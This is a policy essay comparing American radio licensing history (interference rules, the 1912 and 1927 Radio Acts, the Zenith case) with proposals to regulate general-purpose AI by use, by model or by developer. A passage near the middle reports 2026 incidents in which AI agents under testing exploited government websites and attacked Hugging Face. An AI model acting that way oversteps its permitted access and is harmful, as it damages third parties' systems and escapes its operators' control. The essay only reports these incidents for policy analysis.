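# Lessons from radio spectrum licensing for use-based regulation of general-purpose AI

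## Radio licences and the ways to regulate a general tool

Radio is the transmission of information through the air on electromagnetic waves. The same physics is used for ships' distress calls, music stations, airport radar and household Wi-Fi, and governments have regulated radio for more than a century. They have mostly done so through licensing, in which a public authority gives a person permission to transmit and sets conditions on where, how strongly and for what purpose. Less often, they have restricted what radio equipment can do, whoever owns it. Legislators now face a similar choice over general-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which companies build into many kinds of products. They can regulate how people use a model or the model itself.

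### Two stations on one channel

A radio wave's frequency is the number of cycles it goes through each second, measured in hertz. The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that people use to send signals through the air. A station at 830 on the AM dial transmits on 830 kilohertz, or 830,000 cycles a second. *The Invisible Infrastructure*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, explains that a receiver finds that station with a tuner that responds most strongly to one chosen frequency and filters out much of the rest. This fails when two stations use the same frequency and both signals reach the same aerial.

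WCCO in Minneapolis and WUMY in Memphis, almost 700 miles apart, both broadcast on 830 kilohertz. They can share the frequency by day because AM signals then travel mainly along the ground and give useful service to about 100 miles at most, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses non-federal radio in the United States. After sunset, electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere start to reflect the waves back to earth, and a signal can carry for hundreds of miles. If WUMY kept its daytime power at night, its programme would overlap WCCO's, and a listener's radio could not separate the two. Disruption of one transmission's reception by another is called interference.

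The remedy is to reduce transmission power. The FCC's *Revitalization of the AM Radio Service* (2018) lists the Memphis station's power as 8 kilowatts by day and 2 watts by night, a 4,000-fold cut. The FCC conceded that a cut this large amounts to no night service. Two smaller stations that shared 660 kilohertz with WFAN in New York, one in Michigan and one in South Carolina, had to shut down at night.

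Physics only partly explains that outcome. When the FCC proposed to relax the protection, the owners of the big stations warned of "small islands of service in a sea of interference". Some engineers who supported the change replied that noise from power lines, LED lamps and computers had already drowned out the distant night-time signal, so the FCC was silencing local stations to protect a service that no longer existed. Engineers can measure how far a signal travels and how much noise surrounds it, but someone has to decide whose reception to protect.

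Radio regulators act against what they call "harmful interference". Tenhula and Frank (2025), in *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"*, cite an 1899 US Navy report that described signals between two stations becoming "confused and unintelligible" when a third station transmitted within range. Governments then managed radio for decades without a formal definition of harmful interference, until an international conference adopted one in 1947. American regulators took their current definition almost word for word from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio between countries. It appears in the eCFR's *Terms and definitions*, part of the official US code of regulations. Interference is harmful if it endangers radionavigation or another safety service, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service that is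 operating within the rules. Slight extra noise does not qualify, and a station that is breaking the rules has no claim. Many cases fall between slight noise and obstruction, and in 2014 an FCC advisory council called the judgement "technically complex and highly subjective".

ICLE points out that poor receiver design or inadequate filtering may also produce interference that a better set would have rejected. The sender's motive does not affect interference. A sermon and a fraudulent sales pitch, sent from Memphis on the same frequency at the same power, would spoil reception of WCCO equally.

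### What a licence fixes, and who issues it

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), traced the need for American radio licensing to the limited number of available frequencies. Using a frequency does not deplete it, but several people may want the same one in the same place at the same time, and licences keep their uses apart.

Three American authorities have issued such licences in turn. The U.S. Congress (1912) gave the task to the Secretary of Commerce and Labor in its first general radio statute, and the Commerce Department kept it until 1927. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* then created the Federal Radio Commission, whose five members came from five regions of the country. Congress planned to transfer most of the commission's powers to the Secretary of Commerce after one year, but extended the arrangement and replaced the commission with the FCC in 1934. The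 FCC has no authority over the federal government's own transmitters. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration manages the frequencies that federal agencies use.

Licence requirements have changed less than the body that issues licences. In 1927, Congress required applicants to disclose the station's frequencies, location, power, hours of operation and purposes, and their own citizenship, character, finances and technical competence. The list in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for license* is almost the same today.

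Governments first allocate a band of frequencies to one or more services, such as broadcasting or air navigation. The regulator then assigns a frequency within that band by authorising a station to use it. Much of the control over purpose therefore happens before anybody applies for a licence, because a music station cannot use a band allocated only to air navigation, whatever its owner promises.

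A station's location and power together determine who else will receive its signal. The 1912 licence named the station's location and did not authorise the holder to use the apparatus in any other station. Congress also limited ships to one kilowatt within fifteen nautical miles of a naval or military station, and to half a kilowatt within five, except when they were sending or answering distress calls. It required private shore stations to keep silent for the first fifteen minutes of every hour where they could not otherwise avoid interfering with a nearby naval station.

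The 1912 licence also stated the station's purpose, and the 1927 Act went further and let the commission prescribe the nature of the service each class of station would provide. A wrong frequency or too much power can directly spoil someone's reception, and an engineer can measure either from a distance. But to learn whether a station is keeping to its stated purpose, an official generally has to listen to it or examine what its owner does.

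The last element is duration. Congress capped broadcasting licences at three years in 1927 and other licences at five. In 1981 it allowed seven years for radio stations and five for television, and the U.S. Code now allows broadcasters renewable terms of eight years. The time limit reflects a principle that Congress stated at the start of the 1927 Act, that licensees get the use of channels "but not the ownership thereof". Applicants had to sign away any claim to a frequency based on having used it before. The principle survives in the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2014). In practice, the principle gave the commission leverage over anyone who wanted to stay on the air. Under the 1927 Act it could revoke a licence if the holder had lied in the application or failed to operate substantially as the licence set out, and the holder could not transfer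 the licence without official consent.

Two arrangements depart from this pattern by dropping the purpose condition or making it much weaker. Under a flexible-use licence, the regulator fixes frequency, area and power but lets the holder choose the service. Unlicensed use requires no individual licence, but devices must be approved and keep to technical limits, as Wi-Fi routers do.

### Four points at which a regulator can act

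A government that wants to prevent a harm made possible by a general tool can regulate what the user is trying to do, the device, the company that makes it, or the thing that would be harmed.

Amateur radio rules restrict the user's purpose. The official definition limits the amateur service to people interested in radio technique "solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest". An amateur may therefore chat with a friend but not take delivery orders for a business, even with the same set, frequency and power. Ordinary criminal law also applies to what people do with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that identity fraud is already illegal. A person who commits it with the help of an AI model breaks the law, whichever model he used.

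Control of the device starts before it has a user. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) that most electronic devices need FCC equipment authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. An unapproved transmitter is not exempt because its buyer intends no harm. In AI, the advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This control also comes before any use, but because the criteria are unspecified, it is hard to know how far officials are responding to what the models can do rather than to something else.

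The FCC can also bar new equipment because of who made it. It refuses new authorisations for equipment on its Covered List, which contains communications equipment and services that US authorities consider an unacceptable risk to national security. The list traditionally named particular companies. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the government has since extended it to whole categories of foreign-produced technology, so it now covers products as much as firms. For AI, ARI counts three American states that have enacted frontier safety framework laws, which require developers to set out in a document how they manage the risks of their most capable models.

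The fourth method leaves the tool alone and strengthens whatever it might damage. Britain did this when it opened frequencies around 800 megahertz, close to those that carried television, to 4G mobile phones. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimated that the new signals could affect as many as 2.3 million households. *Spectrum Management* (Flanagan, 2018) recounts that the government made the winners of the phone licences set up a company, with a budget of up to £180 million, to send out or install filters for television sets. The company posted nearly a million filters before anyone had complained, and there was much less interference than forecast. The phone masts transmitted as planned. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 takes a similar approach by calling for stronger critical infrastructure, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends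 Solutions*. A hospital network that resists intrusion is safer from all attackers, whether or not they use AI.

American radio law has used all four approaches since its first decades. In 1912 Congress required each licence to state the station's purpose, limited the stray energy that transmitters could emit on other wavelengths, and protected naval stations from interference by nearby stations. In 1927 it added a test of the company, directing the licensing authority to refuse a licence to any firm that a federal court had found guilty, in a final judgment, of unlawfully monopolising radio communication, including by controlling the manufacture of radio equipment.

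### The same choices for AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts by training it on data. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model may lose that status within a year. Officials have used other labels for roughly the same group. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models", from a US executive order, and the European Union's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and notes that the terms are not synonyms.

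Open-weight models and AI agents both complicate rules on how AI is used. Many models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control, so those companies can refuse a request or close an account. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can copy, run and alter it. The International AI Safety Report found that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. An AI agent takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step direction. It may do something that the person who gave it the task did not choose or foresee, which complicates any rule based on the user's purpose.

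Three approaches to regulating AI correspond to the first three points of control in radio:

- **Use-based regulation** sets rules on what people may do with a technology and enforces them against the user, or against the deployer, meaning the business that puts the technology into service.
- **Capability-level control** is a rule on what a device or model is able to do. It applies to whoever makes, sells or releases it, whatever the buyer intends.
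- **Entity-based regulation** applies because of some feature of the company, such as its annual spending on research, and does not depend on any one model or use.

Protecting the target has no place among the three, and a government can combine it with any of them.

A law may not fit under one heading, because what determines whether it applies can differ from what it requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It relied on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra rules. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says such thresholds are attractive because, for a given type of model, training computation is closely related to capability and regulators can measure it fairly easily. The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations, and a minimum training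 cost of $100 million was added later. Developers of models that met these criteria would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. A property of the model determined whether the bill applied, but the duties concerned the developer's conduct, and the bill set no fixed limit on what a model could do. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

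Radio regulators have relied mainly on licences for particular uses and have sometimes regulated the devices. The question for AI is whether rules on use can constrain capable general-purpose models, or whether governments also need to control the models themselves.

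## Arguments for regulating AI by use, model or developer

The case for regulating AI by use starts from existing law, which punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special code for hammer makers. Perault (2025) drew this comparison in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He extended it to the internet, where American lawmakers put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email but held people liable for what they did with them. For AI, he wants prosecutors to enforce existing law on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and unfair trade practices, and he accepts that they may need money and technical training. He argues that any new law should address a risk for which there is evidence, and that its benefits should exceed its costs, including any harm to competition.

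Perault is concerned about competition because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance and startups cannot. Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in this argument, but the argument does not depend on it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a similar case in April 2024, in remarks that Willison (2024) reposted. Howard argued that a model's maker, like the maker of a word processor, cannot rule out harmful use, and that if the law made such makers liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create general-purpose tools.

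Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes an argument specific to general-purpose AI. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, points out that a test before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and context a system might meet, including tools not yet invented. He would keep pre-release testing as a minimum and have independent assessors watch how systems behave after deployment, with duties that increase with a system's impact and autonomy. The title's comparison with people supports his argument less than it seems to, because he also cites driving and medicine as activities that the state governs partly through baseline qualifications, and a driving test checks ability before anyone gets hurt.

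John deVadoss, writing in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, objected to any licence for publishing a model. He argued that weights are easy to copy and that requiring permission before publication raises problems under American free-speech law. He proposed that duties increase with the risk of the deployment. He mistakenly counted California's SB 53 among the schemes that require permission. Analysts for the California State Assembly found that it requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe particular standards.

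### Laws on conduct and laws on AI use

Two different policies are called use-based regulation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, distinguished them in May 2024 in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. OpenAI had just demonstrated a model that could talk in real time, and one of its researchers had used his phone's camera to ask the model to guess his emotional state. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The ban covers only AI systems, so a manager may lawfully guess a colleague's emotions from their face, but the same guess by ChatGPT could be unlawful.

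Ball calls the European rule use-level regulation, because legislators go through the uses of AI and write a rule for each. He prefers what he calls conduct-level regulation, under which the law treats fraud the same with or without a computer, and legislators amend the law only where it is too burdensome or AI makes a new crime possible. Perault's hammer argument supports conduct laws but not a long list of restricted AI uses, although both policies act on the user or deployer.

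The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 1709), which Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced in December 2024, shows how far such a list can reach. Fortune (2025) reported that the bill would have banned some uses and put heavy duties on the developers and deployers of any high-risk system "that is a substantial factor to a consequential decision". According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, consequential decisions were those that materially affected a person's access to essential services, including hiring.

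Ball and Ramakrishnan applied this wording to a job advert. When a business posts a vacancy on social media, the platform's algorithm picks who sees it, and people who do not see it are less likely to apply. On a literal reading, the algorithm has affected access to employment, so the business would have to write a risk management plan and an algorithmic impact assessment for its use of social media. It could have to do the same if it used a language model to help draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a judge might dismiss this reading as absurd, but the employer would be relying on the judge to do so.

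Their example uses a small business, but by their own summary the bill exempted users that federal rules class as small, so the example should use a larger employer. A court could also have held that a platform's sorting of posts is not a "substantial factor" in who gets the job. The bill was dead by June 2025, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, so no court could decide the question. Texas passed a different AI law, HB 149, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists as effective from January 2026. The job advert example exposes a loose definition, which better drafting might fix. It is harder to draft around their other objection, that generalist legislators cannot foresee the uses of a technology that may open new kinds of commerce and science.

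The breadth of use rules also leads some people who worry about frontier models to prefer rules on the models. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Ball was answering, had written that use rules often cover far more than rules on a specific technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that officials who regulate use have to check on everyone, while a laboratory can deal with a rule on its model by itself. Hammond replied to Ball that conduct laws would be better than the European list, but that this didn't affect whether a computing threshold is a good way to choose laboratories for oversight.

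### The case for rules on the model

Supporters of regulating models worry most about irreversible harms, because punishment comes too late to prevent them. They also disagree with supporters of use-based rules about where the danger arises. Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model". He argued that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulators cannot keep up with the more extreme risks by addressing uses one at a time.

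California's bill SB 1047 followed this reasoning. Its final version, archived in AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered any model a company made by training one of these further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds.

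Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

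The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of similar gravity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not. The ban on release was the closest the bill came to capability-level control, although it depended on a judgement about reasonable risk rather than a list of forbidden abilities.

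Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold a large system to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it was deployed in a risky setting. The first objection implies a broader bill and the second a narrower one, but both are fair criticisms of regulating by model size. Mowshowitz replied in a blog post, *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* (thezvi), that the alternative was to let companies develop such systems unsafely and then restrict what people may do with them, with no way to enforce the restriction on users "let alone on the systems themselves".

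### What a compute threshold misses

In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, which illustrated his worry about small models. It was a much smaller version of o1, a model that had learned to work through a problem before answering, and it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Their inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from a Microsoft paper that suggests o1-mini has about 100 billion parameters, and parameters are not the same as training operations. Within months, OpenAI's later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

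The difficulty is not limited to small models, because a threshold on training compute also leaves out inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer. The o1 models do better when they have more of it and more time to answer. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Ansari compared the EU and British regimes with an American executive order that is no longer in force, and found that all of them rely on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. He still thinks thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

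Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when its training ends. A covered model might also produce a far more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A state legislature could settle these questions, but another state might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

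A law could instead name the dangerous abilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this for now, partly because researchers do not agree on how to measure such abilities. They also argue that it would give developers a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, since finding one would trigger regulation. The public relies on developers' own tests for much of what it knows about these abilities.

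Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why legislators still rely on computing thresholds. Programs that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants all make decisions about people, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation can cover them. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce software, which raise concerns about unsuitable material, client confidentiality and security holes respectively. These uses mostly share technical features, such as computing and model size. Such features are easy to measure but poor indicators of harm, so the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

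Rules on a technique also give people a reason to switch techniques. Wang and colleagues cite EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may carry comparable or greater risks.

They would nonetheless allow technical rules under three conditions: rules on use and harm are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the damage. Their example is nuclear safety, where waiting for harm to occur is inadequate. AI that helps someone make a biological weapon may be another such case, though the attacker would still need materials and a laboratory, which governments can control without regulating the model.

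### Rules on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the AI developer, much as regulators supervise banks. American regulators approve medicines one by one because a medicine that has left the factory does not normally become riskier through anything its maker does later. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI company might similarly create risk by letting a foreign government steal an important algorithm, hiring a saboteur, or using an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A rule on the properties of models would miss much of that risk.

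Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing or training models on extensive, diverse data with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they leave open the duties, which could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

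This spending trigger handles o1-mini better than SB 1047 would have. A company above the threshold can owe duties for its small models as well as its large ones, and spending on failed training runs counts towards the threshold. Somebody still has to make a technical judgement about which research aims at general ability, and a company with a large robotics or advertising business could dispute that judgement.

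Events in 2026 strengthened the case for regulating how AI companies work internally. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe badly designed experiments by AI companies that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were still in research and testing, with no customer or deployer involved, so a rule on deployment could have bound only the developer. SB 1047's ban on release would not have applied, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, but the bill's duties on security and shutdown began before training. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw the opposite lesson from Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. They argue that guarantees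 from the technology are "practically impossible", so governments should put guardrails on its use and consequences. That conclusion fits products on the market better than laboratory experiments that go wrong.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are confident that a company could not escape their scheme by splitting its research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, they argue, and with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and that prospect is closer than when they wrote. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptical observers rated roughly level with the best public models from early that year, according to Truth on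 the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). A duty on the developer of an open-weight model does not cover copies that other people already hold.

### A former radio regulator's view

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), an essay for the think tank Brookings, Tom Wheeler compared AI with radio and supported the agency and safety standards but not the licences. Wheeler chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million radio licences.

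His first reason is that licences come to serve their holders. Broadcasting licences were originally meant in part to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but Wheeler recounts that the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. Only licensees could broadcast, and their control of the airwaves gave them economic power that became political power. Wheeler speaks from experience, but he cites no particular rule that the industry defeated, so his account needs checking against the history.

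Wheeler's second reason is that people can evade licensing when equipment is cheap. One pirate radio station that the FCC closed consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. He expects people to build "pirate AI" on freely available models. The comparison probably understates the problem, because FCC vehicles with direction-finding equipment can trace a pirate station's transmissions, but someone running a downloaded model at home sends out no signal to trace. Wheeler also assumed that open models were smaller and weaker than the leading ones, and Kimi K3 shows how much that gap has narrowed.

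Wheeler prefers the FCC's technical standards for devices, and he wants AI rules to focus on effects as those standards do. He gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that gave off a weak radio signal. Its maker had to meet FCC limits on the toy's effects but could otherwise design it freely. Yet those limits applied to the toy itself, however a child used it, so they were a capability-level control rather than a rule on use. Engineers can also measure a toy's radio emissions, while Wang and colleagues explain why general-purpose models are harder to test: they have no single task to check against, people use them in ways far outside any test, and small changes in how someone adapts a model can alter the result.

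The same FCC standards qualify Perault's claim that no single law regulates how computers are built. They apply to any device that emits radio signals, so the government does regulate computers before they are sold, though these standards limit only the interference a computer can cause and not the computing it can do.

Wheeler's proposal for a specialist agency still has supporters. In December 2026, Ramzanali and Lenhart called for one in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that the federal government has built up "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other purposes and industries to new technology, an approach close to the one Perault recommends.

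### Claims that the radio record can test

Perault and Howard's argument depends on rules for users remaining effective when a tool is cheap and widely owned. Governments have tried to enforce such rules on owners of two-way radios and on unlicensed broadcasters, and records of those efforts can show how often officials found offenders and whether the rules survived. Researchers can also use the history of radio licensing to test Wheeler's claim about licensees, particularly where regulators let holders of valuable frequencies change what they used them for.

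The argument for regulating models depends on the limits that developers build in continuing to work after users get the model. Bans on certain radio devices are relevant here, as are routers whose owners can replace the software. These routers are radio's closest equivalent to open-weight models, which anyone can alter.

Radio offers fewer lessons for the other disputes. The 1927 bar on monopolists singled out companies for market power, and the FCC's Covered List does so for national security, but neither targets careless research. The Supreme Court traced the need for radio licences to the limited number of frequencies. A model can be copied without limit, so radio is a poor precedent for licensing the publication of weights. Only tests on AI models can show whether danger rises with training compute. Transmitters do not choose targets by themselves, so the laboratory incidents of 2026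 have no close counterpart in radio.

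## The American radio law that could not refuse a licence, 1912–1927

Before 1912 anyone in the United States could operate a radio transmitter without permission. Amateurs quarrelled with the Navy over interference, and a few allegedly sent fake distress calls and forged naval orders. Most other countries already licensed their stations, as a 1906 international convention called on them to do. The US Senate ratified that convention only in April 1912, after learning that the country would otherwise not be invited to the next conference. Twelve days later the Titanic sank, and in August Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912.

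### A law for ships and telegraph companies

Officials then identified stations by wavelength, the distance in metres between one wave crest and the next. A longer wavelength means a lower frequency, and 300 metres corresponds to about 1,000 kilohertz. Congress wrote nineteen technical regulations into the 1912 Act itself. Commercial stations could not use wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which the government reserved for itself. Private stations that neither did business by radio nor developed equipment for sale could not go above 200 metres without special authority, which confined most amateurs to wavelengths that engineers thought nearly useless. Every station had to stop sending when it heard a distress call, while a ship in distress could cause as much interference as possible. Anyone who sent a false distress call risked five years in prison.

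The Secretary of Commerce and Labor had little to do beyond issuing licences. The House committee behind the bill compared the system to the register of some 25,000 American merchant ships. In October 1912 the Attorney General advised the Secretary that he had no general power to regulate radio.

These rules suited operators who exchanged short messages, because if two ships called at once, one could wait a few minutes. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes what most historians treat as the start of commercial broadcasting, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA sent election results on 2 November 1920 to the few people nearby who owned receivers. Each broadcaster wanted a frequency to itself for hours every evening, when all the others wanted to be on the air too. The Act's wording was broad enough to cover stations that sent voice and music, but Congress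 had provided no way to choose between them. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use rules for AI because legislators cannot foresee the uses of a new technology, and this objection fits the Congress of 1912 well.

### Hoover's classes of station

Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in March 1921, set the rules for broadcasters himself. In December 1921 his department put all entertainment broadcasts on 360 metres and all market and weather reports on 485, so stations in the same city had to take turns. In the summer of 1922 it opened a second entertainment wavelength, 400 metres, for a new "Class B" of stations that transmitted at 500 to 1,000 watts and did not play phonograph records. More than 500 stations were broadcasting by the end of that year. By November 1924 broadcasters had a band from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, with Class B stations in the lower part and weaker Class A stations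 in the upper part.

Hoover consulted the industry at four national conferences, and stations mostly went along with him. But Congress had never mentioned phonograph records or classes of station, and Hoover knew that some of his actions were legally doubtful.

His department was also still using licence forms designed for telegraphy. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) reprinted the licence that Zenith, a radio manufacturer, held in 1925 for its station WJAZ near Chicago. The form had blanks for the charge per word and the type of spark gap, and it obliged the station to carry messages for anyone who paid the lawful rate. Another clause permitted "broadcasting entertainment and like matter". Zenith could broadcast only from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric did not want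 the time for its Denver station.

### Two defeats in court

The Intercity Radio Company, a telegraph business, was the first company to defeat Hoover in court. It had sent messages between New York and other cities since January 1920 under a series of licences. When the last one expired in November 1921, Hoover refused to issue another because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with government and private stations. A lower court ordered him to grant the licence, and he appealed.

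Judges can order an official to carry out a plain duty, but they will not normally tell him how to use his discretion, so the appeal depended on whether Congress had given Hoover any discretion over licences. In the D.C. Circuit's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), Justice Van Orsdel found that it had not. Congress had written the regulations itself, aiming to minimise interference that it knew nobody could prevent altogether. Van Orsdel agreed with the Attorney General's 1912 opinion, cited the committee's comparison with merchant ships, and concluded that Hoover had to issue the licence and name a wavelength. Hoover's only choice was which wavelength would cause the least interference, so he had to license the newcomer even if every wavelength was crowded.

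Intercity then closed its New York station, and the Supreme Court never heard the appeal that Hoover's department had planned. In 1969, the Supreme Court read the D.C. Circuit's ruling as denying Hoover the power to refuse licences but leaving him the power to assign frequencies.

Zenith challenged that remaining power. Its president, E. F. McDonald, moved WJAZ to 329.5 metres (about 910 kilohertz), which American stations had left to Canada under an informal agreement, and broadcast outside the Thursday slot. The government prosecuted Zenith and McDonald for operating a station in breach of its licence, a crime punishable by a $500 fine and loss of the equipment. Neither side disputed the facts.

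Judge James Wilkerson found for Zenith on 16 April 1926. Congress had told the Secretary to state a station's hours on its licence, but had not let him make his own regulations. Wilkerson thought that "hours" probably referred to the Act's one rule on sharing time, the quarter-hour of silence that protected naval stations. The word was at least ambiguous, and a court may not convict someone under a criminal law that does not clearly cover what he did. Wilkerson also saw a constitutional problem, because if Hoover could divide an evening between Zenith and General Electric, Congress should have given him a standard for doing so, and Wilkerson could not find one. Finally, Zenith had broken one of the Act's own regulations, the 200-metre limit on private stations, and the specific penalty Congress had set for that, only $100, took precedence over the general crime.

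The Zenith ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Wilkerson threw out a criminal charge and said he did not need to decide the other questions. The government could apparently still have sought the $100 penalty and revoked the licence for repeated violations, though after the Intercity ruling Zenith could presumably have demanded a new licence. The larger change came on 8 July 1926, when William Donovan, the Acting Attorney General, advised that the Secretary could not assign channels, fix hours or limit power, and that any remedy would need new legislation. Hoover then stopped enforcing his assignments.

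### Open air, July 1926 to February 1927

Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926, when controls lapsed, and February 1927, according to the Supreme Court in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). This brought the total to 732, so there were probably a little over 530 in July. Existing stations also changed frequency and raised their power as they liked.

Listeners often heard the interference as a whistle. When two signals of slightly different frequency reach a receiver together, they produce a tone at the difference between their frequencies, so stations 2 kilohertz apart add a 2-kilohertz squeal to both programmes. Most transmitters of the 1920s could not hold a frequency precisely, so this happened even between stations that meant to use the same one. It was worst at night, when signals travelled furthest.

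Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927) reported that the New York station WHN had hired a former mayor, John Hylan, to sue another station, WRNY, for "planting a steady whistle on its programs". The magazine blamed WJAZ almost entirely for the mess, and joked that keeping to an assigned frequency had gone out of fashion. It also complained that a long-distance listener late in the evening would usually find as many stations from Chicago as from the rest of the country combined.

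### The power to refuse

The House and the Senate each passed a radio bill in 1926 but disagreed about who should regulate radio. In December they agreed on a stopgap resolution, preserved in a note to the U.S. Code, that limited the length of broadcasting licences. The resolution also ruled out ownership of frequencies (Moss and Fein, 2003, *Radio Regulation Revisited*). President Coolidge signed the full Radio Act on 23 February 1927.

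Under the new law, meeting the formal conditions no longer entitled an applicant to a licence. The Federal Radio Commission could grant one only if it found that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress attached nearly the same phrase to the commission's powers to classify stations and assign frequency bands, which gave a legal basis to the kind of system Hoover had improvised. With this phrase, Congress answered Wilkerson's question about what standard the regulator should follow, but the phrase was vague and Congress did not define it. Even the dissent in the 1943 Supreme Court case accepted that Congress had to leave the commission considerable discretion to choose between rival claimants.

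Applicants could appeal to the D.C. court, which at first could revise the commission's decisions outright. Congress limited the court to questions of law in 1930. The Federal Judicial Center quotes a radio expert who in 1938 called the chances of a successful appeal "infinitesimal", since the court had set aside the commission's findings only once in seven years.

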